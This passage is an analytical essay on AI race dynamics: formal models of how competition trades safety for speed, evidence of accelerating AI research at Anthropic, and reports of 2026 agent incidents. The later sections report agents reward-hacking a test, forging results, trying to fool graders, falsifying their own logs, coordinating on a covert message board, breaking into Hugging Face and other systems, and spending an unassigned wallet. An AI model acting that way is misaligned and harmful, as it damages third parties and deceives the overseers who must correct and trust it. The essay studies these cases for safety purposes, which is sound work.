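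exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time. This rises to 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. If *m* is close to zero, giving up safety barely helps, and both states choose full safety.

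Decisiveness also changes the result about secrecy. With *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the most dangerous case is private information when *m* is below 6 and public information when *m* is above 6. As a race becomes less decisive, a leader that can see a close rival has much less reason to cut corners, and the rival becomes more careful in response. A state that can't see its rival adjusts more slowly. It is still at least as safe for states not to know their own capability as to know it.

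The advantage of secrecy in a decisive race may be small, though. For the same *µ* and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for both private and public information when *m* is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra effort would help. Scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. This fits the model, but the war would also explain most of the change.

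Their examples about information have a similar problem. Both involve the United States and the Soviet Union in the same period, and the United States hurried both times, so it is hard to tell whether the information made the difference. They class the missile race of the 1950s as a case of private information, since the United States couldn't check Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about the Soviet arsenal. They class the space race as a case of public information between close rivals. Everyone could see the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later, after a failed attempt in December.

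Two cases in which no race followed are better contrasts. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have not tried to race the nuclear powers, whose lead is large and well known. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were.

### If the follower can cause the disaster

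Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In this version, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's, with weight *γ* on the winner's. The original model has *γ* = 1. At *γ* = 0.5, the winner's and loser's safety count equally, which might be realistic if each side runs dangerous tests before anyone has won.

This makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with no information, moving *γ* from 1 to 0.5 lowers each team's safety from 75% to 37.5%. Cutting corners still raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, but the team's choice now affects only half of the total safety, so it has less reason to be careful. When capabilities are known, total safety also falls because the loser's choices now count directly, and the loser is usually the weaker and less careful team.

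A longer lead may not help in such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing earlier work by Stafford and others, report that a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A desperate follower may take chances that it would not take if it were level with the leader, and the resulting disaster can harm even a perfectly careful leader. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

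*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also lets any player cause the disaster, and its players can differ in how much they value winning. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and a disaster occurs if the loosest restrictions are looser than some unknown limit. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival can therefore relax to that rival's level without raising the risk of disaster, which improves its chance of winning. All the players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the preferences of the player that values winning most.

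In the 2013 model with two teams and public information, the leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity, because the formula comes from the point at which the follower stops competing. Even a leader that didn't care who won would cut corners, because it would rather win at 10% safety than let a rival win at 0%. This partly answers the objection that real labs don't share the same enmity.

Polborn's model differs from the 2013 model on how the number of rivals affects safety. The gain from relaxing restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five, so two rivals can be the worst case if the players value the prize much less than they fear the disaster. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more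 firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Fairly small changes to the model change the answer, so we shouldn't be confident that merging labs would make a race safer.

### Choosing safety once, and at the expense of speed

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety once and keeps it until someone wins. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that a lab might greatly increase its precautions once its leaders believed their current work was an existential risk. If so, learning about its own progress could make a lab more careful, which would weaken the result that such knowledge is dangerous. Later models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), let firms change their speed during the race.

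The risk also depends on whether a team can commit to a safety level in advance. Suppose A has a lead of 0.1 and could bind itself to full safety before B chose. B would then win by setting its safety just below 90%, and the risk would be about 10% instead of 90%. A wouldn't want to make this commitment at *e* = 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, commitment can help the firm that makes it. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rivals respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off.

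A more basic objection is that safety doesn't always slow a lab down. It pleases customers, and it may also help the lab's engineers work faster, because the system does what they ask. One reply is to define *s* as only the precautions that don't help a team win. The model then still works, but it covers less of what labs call safety, and a lab could do a lot of useful safety work without falling behind.

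Competition can even make firms slower. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and because the two systems are similar, the rival also learns something about its own. When moving first brings a big advantage, both firms may release too early. But when private tests reveal little, a firm may prefer to wait and let its rival find the problems. The firm that releases first then takes the risk while the other learns from the result, which is one of the better arguments that being ahead is dangerous.

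The 2013 model treats a disaster as no worse than the most bitter defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, each of two states can race, which carries a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause, which carries no risk. The leading state can still win while pausing, but its chances are lower if the other races.

Suppose the winner takes everything, luck plays a fairly small part, and both states think a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they are equally capable, each will pause or race depending on which it expects the other to do. If one is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale of capability, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower will race. The follower then has about a 38% chance of winning, so the total risk of disaster is about 6%, all of it from the follower.

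## How speed itself adds danger

In the 2013 model and its successors, a team gains speed by giving up precautions. But speed can be dangerous even if a lab skips nothing, because people learn how to control AI over time, and a faster lab has learned less by the time it reaches each level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions both problems, saying that a race would leave less time to work on alignment and would also draw time and resources away from safety research.

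*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) isolates the problem of lost time by having every lab in its model use the same 5% of its computing power for safety research. Each lab chooses only how much computing power to put into making its AI more capable.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan writes the monthly rate of catastrophe as

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × rate of change of *F*] × e^(−*S*)

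Here *F* is the capability of a lab's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. State hazard, *h*, is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It accrues every month, even if the lab stops improving the model. Step hazard, *k*, is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Each unit of safety knowledge cuts both hazards by about 63%.

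The rate of change of *F* appears in the equation, so a faster lab is in more danger in any given month. That doesn't make the whole journey more dangerous, though. A lab that doubles its speed doubles its monthly step hazard but needs half as many months, as in the first section's example. Over the full gain from 0 to 1, the sum is

total hazard = ∫₀¹ [*h*(*F*)/speed + *k*(*F*)] × e^(−*S*) d*F*

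Speed no longer multiplies the step hazard, and it divides the state hazard, because a faster lab spends less time at each level. Speed can raise the total only through *S*, because a faster lab has less safety knowledge when it reaches each level.

Suppose a lab goes from 0 to 1 at a steady pace, in either 10 or 20 months. The table shows its chance of catastrophe with only step hazard (*k* = 1) or only state hazard (*h* = 0.1 a month). In the cases with safety learning, *S* starts at zero and grows by 0.1 a month.

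| | 10 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Step hazard, no safety learning | 63% | 63% |
| Step hazard, with safety learning | 47% | 35% |
| State hazard, no safety learning | 63% | 86% |
| State hazard, with safety learning | 47% | 58% |

With step hazard, slowing down reduces the total hazard only if there is learning. Without learning, the total is 1 at either speed. With learning, it is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63, for the fast lab and 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)), or 0.43, for the slow one.

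With state hazard, slowing down increases the risk. The slow lab becomes safer over time, but it is exposed for extra months that the fast lab avoids. Gan shows that this holds for any constant state hazard when there is no step hazard, however fast the lab learns.

The result can reverse if the state hazard comes mostly at high capability. Suppose it is zero until the last quarter of the scale and 0.4 a month after that. The chance of catastrophe is then 34% for the fast lab and 30% for the slow one, because the slow lab's extra early months add no risk and what it learns in them lowers its risk later. A lab that wants to take its time is therefore better off doing so while its models are still fairly safe.

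The equation also helps distinguish the leader's risk from the fastest advancer's. In the first section's other example, lab A led while lab B advanced twice as fast. If state hazard rises with capability, A faces more of it than B. If each step carries the same hazard at every level, B faces twice as much step hazard each month because it takes twice as many steps.

However, B trains models at levels A has already explored, so their properties are better understood. B also reaches each level later, when safety knowledge has had more time to grow. At the rate of learning Gan uses, a lab that reaches a level one year after another lab faces about 64% less hazard there. This supports the idea that trouble is most likely to start at the leader, if the follower's safety knowledge grows as quickly as the leader's.

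### Where the numbers come from

Gan applies the equation to a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and the rest into serving customers. Its computing power doubles every six months, and by the end its models make research ten times as fast for the same computing power. The period lasts 18 months, but the lab covers the second half of the capability scale in about the last three months. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in that second half, and that state and step hazard contribute equally.

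In the scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both this figure and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

The value of safety research is also an input. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe falls to 40% when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and calculates that safety knowledge must grow at a rate of 0.086 a month to produce it. Continued exposure during the pause adds only about 0.02 to the total hazard, because the models are still weak, while a year of learning cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49.

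Gan assumed that slowing down is worthwhile, so the model can show how labs would behave if that were true, but not whether it is true. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, slowing down would add danger at every speed in this calibration.

At full speed, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction is about 0.083, or 8.3%, which Gan calls the value of a month. If the takeoff period lasted only 9 months but was just as dangerous overall, each month of exposure would be more dangerous, and the value of a month would fall to about 4.6%.

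### Why the labs don't slow down

A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing. Otherwise, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

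*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is now the prize's share of the labs' total value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If every lab had to move at the same speed, chosen to maximize their combined payoff, the threshold would be only *r*, or 0.25%.

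The 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize. The common rule removes it because the labs all arrive together, so none gains an advantage. Of the remaining 0.75%, 0.25% comes from ordinary impatience and 0.5% from what Gan calls the hazard externality. If one lab speeds up and adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, all three labs lose expected value, but the lab that sped up counts only its own loss.

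The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the externality or both. The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
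| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan chose *κ* to make racing labs spend 50% on capability research, so the first row isn't a prediction. Gan finds that the same labs would take 69 months under a common rule.

That figure is hard to take literally. Spending 0.06% on capability research is close to stopping, and it produces any progress only because computing power keeps doubling and would grow about 2,900 times over 69 months. The labs in the model also don't care about customer revenue before the takeoff period ends, although real labs need it to pay for their computers. In the last row, which is more realistic, the rule can delay arrival by at most a year and still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 28 points.

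### How much is due to the contest

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, which suggests that the contest explains 91% of that reduction. But if Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

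The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much for the same private gain. Without the externality, the contest contributes 2.5% to the threshold instead of 7.5%. Neither force alone would make labs race anywhere near full speed, so attributing 91% of the danger to the contest is misleading.

Gan also reports a version in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, with 0.72% of computing power going to capability research and a takeoff lasting about 48 months. The contest explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the externality now explains more of the gap than the contest does.

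The value of a month in this version is only 1.7%. Less danger gives labs less reason to slow down. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to push labs past 50% without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If such estimates are right, we should expect labs to hurry even without a prize for being first.

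Impatience might change too. Tan discusses a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner, who found that people discount the future more heavily as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it. Gan keeps the discount rate at 3% a year no matter how dangerous the race becomes.

### More labs, shared findings and one careful lab

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each of them hurry more. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, finish in under 15 months, and face an 81% chance. Gan assumes that labs all moving at a given speed create the same total hazard however many there are, so this increase comes entirely from haste. If each new lab also brings its own hazard, the labs may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to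 five labs.

These results are very sensitive to the number of labs and to *κ*. Removing one lab lowers spending on research from 50% to 11%, and adding one raises it to 95%. Halving or doubling *κ* has a similar effect. Nobody knows the real value of *κ*, so we can be more confident in the direction of these effects than in their size.

Requiring more safety research helps less than it might, because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab had to spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule. Similarly, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but racing labs would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

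Complete openness slows the labs to the pace the common rule sets. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Any lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each lab would weigh its own benefit from speed against the full increase in the shared danger.

In practice, openness would fall short of this. Gan points out that labs publish with a delay, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. The model's hazard also covers only loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the harm people might do with published methods.

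One lab slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of this fall comes from nearly removing one of the three sources of danger, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed. Rivals may even speed up in response to a modest slowdown if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value.

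Each of the faster labs is then about 20 times as likely as the careful lab to cause the catastrophe, but the careful lab loses everything too. So the model supports the claim that a catastrophe tends to start at the fastest developer, but not that the fastest developer loses more than the others.

These results assume that each lab chooses a speed once and keeps it, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to each other. The labs in Gan's model also start from equal positions, so the results can't show how a lab would behave once it had a lead.

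### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, and safety spending doesn't change. Extra firms are also dangerous in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but there it's because they divide a fixed pool of resources and spend more of it on speed.

In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

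An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and a disaster is worth −20 to every firm. With two firms, the chance of disaster might be 25%, so the winner expects 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20, or 2.5. With five firms moving faster, the chance might be 40%, and the winner expects −2. But a firm that lets an equally reckless rival win expects 0.4 × −20, or −8, so it would still rather win. This is the same trap as Tan's suicide region, except that having too many firms causes it.

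Gan's labs can never be in this position, because at worst they end up with nothing. A company may well see going out of business as the worst that can happen, but its employees and everyone else have more to lose.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk on one side of the critical size and lower it on the other. The same restriction on resources such as computing power could therefore make a market with a few firms safer and one with many firms more dangerous, or the reverse.

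### Evidence that the pace is rising

The most detailed evidence about a real lab comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

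Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

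Competition makes it harder for outsiders to find out how fast AI developers are moving. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Part of the estimated speed-up depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

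For AI to double the overall pace of AI progress, it must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effect of extra labor grows only with its square root, so labor must become roughly four to nine times as productive. Cotra puts the figure at around ten now, because the easiest discoveries are already gone. Anthropic's staff informally reported a productivity gain of about twelve times.

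If these estimates are right, a self-reinforcing lead is more plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Anthropic was both leading and accelerating in late 2026, but it is less clear that it was accelerating more than its rivals or advancing the fastest. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Anthropic may be pulling away, but METR also suggested that earlier scores might have been too low, or that other labs might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

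METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. METR's older estimate, recounted in *METR Time Horizons*, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold each year.

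That post, written after METR updated its estimates earlier in the year, already put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November. But growth in time horizons doesn't seem to have accelerated much during 2026 either, so this measure supports a recent doubling less strongly than Anthropic's index does.

Both measures favor tasks with clear answers. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can train models easily because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress on other tasks might not have sped up as much.

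*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. These differences are a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of real job that AI can do. They are weaker evidence against METR's findings about Anthropic, which rest on other data.

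### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate, and if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 10, 2026), part of its preparation to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

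Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low.

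This disagreement shows another way speed can be dangerous. Benchmarks reveal faster progress only after a lab has done the research behind it. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged, in an earlier version of its filing, that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. A lab that plans to slow down when progress becomes too fast may therefore start too late, and the delay matters more the faster the lab is moving.

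The danger added by acceleration depends on whether safety research speeds up too. At Gan's rate of learning, a lab that reaches a given capability level in 6 months instead of 12 faces about 1.7 times as much hazard at that level. But if AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the lab would know as much about safety at each level as before and would be exposed for half as long, so its total risk would be lower than at the old pace.

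METR's estimate covers capability on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle this question. Some safety research consists of such tasks, for example searching for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Answers about whether a new model has goals its developers didn't intend are harder to check automatically, so AI may speed up that research less. Anthropic also warns in its filing that, as Claude does more of its research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes". Its staff would then understand less of the company's work just as its models became more capable.

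## What has gone wrong at the leading labs

The formal models differ on where an accident is most likely to start. In Gan's model, a lab that races is far more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that holds back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower may be the one that races, because the leader is far enough ahead to pause. Real accidents are a rough check on these results, and there were many in 2026. Most involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running programs.

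### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions ruled out every other method. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access.

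METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

On July 8, some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so probably no more than 6% of them joined.

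Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version didn't include one.

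This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find clues about the scoring. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 took part in the attack, and a few refused. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined quickly. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assigned task, but they joined because it might help the group.

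Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. After losing access to Hugging Face on July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

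This was much less serious than any of the four kinds of collapse, but it is important evidence about where trouble starts. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so tests of public models would have missed the main source of the danger. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable size that OpenAI did release.

### The causes that investigators named

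OpenAI blames the agents' behavior partly on training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems that tested them, and training then reinforced this behavior. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI also trains some models to work in teams, and it believes that this taught agents to cooperate where it had not allowed them to.

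The tasks made things worse. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that reasoned most produced most of the activity.

Agents also accepted instructions from one another too easily. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission.

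OpenAI had left out safeguards that it used elsewhere. In a later experiment, the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT made agents less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, by a factor of 100 or more in the best case. OpenAI also wasn't running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

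There were also earlier warnings. An agent left the first known message for other agents on May 12, and a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On July 4, heavy use by agents crashed the shared repository. The security team fixed one flaw and rebuilt the repository, which happened to erase the messages. But the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI approved new tests on July 7, and agents had a new board running the next day.

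### Haste or capability

Neither OpenAI nor METR names haste as a cause, though the timing suggests it may have been one. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after opening a security investigation, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), while agents were using the new message board. But the people who approved the restart may have thought the problem was fixed, and a lab with no competitors could make the same mistake.

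METR's investigation could not have settled whether haste was to blame. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded examining how the behavior arose during training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled its response. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI examined more of the causes, but a company has little reason to name its own haste as one of them.

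The evidence better supports the narrower claim that OpenAI's models gained capabilities faster than its safeguards improved. OpenAI says as much when it promises to keep safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed". This is close to the mechanism in Gan's model, where a fast lab reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. Unlike the lab in Gan's model, OpenAI already had some of the necessary safeguards but had not applied them. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to extend those safeguards to its internal tests.

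The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also explained the incident without mentioning speed. In a September essay, he argued that automated graders had probably rewarded cheating they failed to notice during earlier training. A lab under pressure might check its graders less carefully, but his argument would apply to a slow lab too.

### Other incidents in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a public page of cases where its agents had misbehaved. The page listed 19 by mid-October, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The earliest was from January and the latest from October 6. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

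OpenAI called two of the four newest cases critical. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. An AI grader didn't consistently mark the behavior as wrong. In the other critical case, an agent looking up public data gained access to live systems and changed them.

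In a third case, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the October 6 case, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

OpenAI did not tell Forlini which government website the agent had entered. The incident may or may not be the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which also happened in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn about the Medicare breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

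Some incidents became public only because journalists found them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips for cheating on their tests. OpenAI said in a statement that it had considered the incident similar to cases it had already shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behavior (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

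Anthropic had a comparable problem during testing, when a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three outside organizations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so this behavior is not unique to OpenAI's training.

The labs' strongest models may be harder to control than these cases suggest. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Insiders' opinions are weaker evidence than a transcript or an incident report, but these opinions concern models that outsiders can't test, and the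 Hugging Face attack began with such a model.

### Why the leaders' records may look worse than they are

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen, what share the lab detects and what share of those it publishes. Suppose labs A and B each have 20 incidents in a year. A detects 16 and publishes 12 of them, while B detects five and publishes one. A then looks 12 times as dangerous as B, although both had the same number of incidents.

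METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogs 44 cases, collected mostly before the Hugging Face attack. METR found 18 in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 taken from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. These last two figures count only published cases, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents were seven times as prone to misbehavior as OpenAI's. A few months later, OpenAI's own page listed 19 cases.

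METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Its list of incidents leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behavior and includes only the most interesting cases from METR's own evaluations, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The list is useful for learning what agents can do, but not for comparing how often different labs' agents misbehave.

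Even a victim may not know whose agents attacked it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20, and then told Hugging Face. A lab with weaker monitoring might never have made the connection, and the attack might have been mistaken for ordinary crime.

Leaders are also more likely than followers with weaker models to attract outside scrutiny. The US government had OpenAI limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model. Hiscott and colleagues compare this with an earlier directive for Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities.

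Leaders find more problems because they run more safety tests, but the tests can also cause problems. OpenAI ran ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards its models needed, and the test led to the attack. Anthropic's agents also attacked outside organizations during testing. An assessment of where trouble is most likely to start should include the danger that leaders create by running more tests.

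### Whether followers are safer or only weaker

Followers might have fewer serious incidents because their models can't yet cause them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and combined several previously unknown security flaws, which a weaker model might have tried and failed to do.

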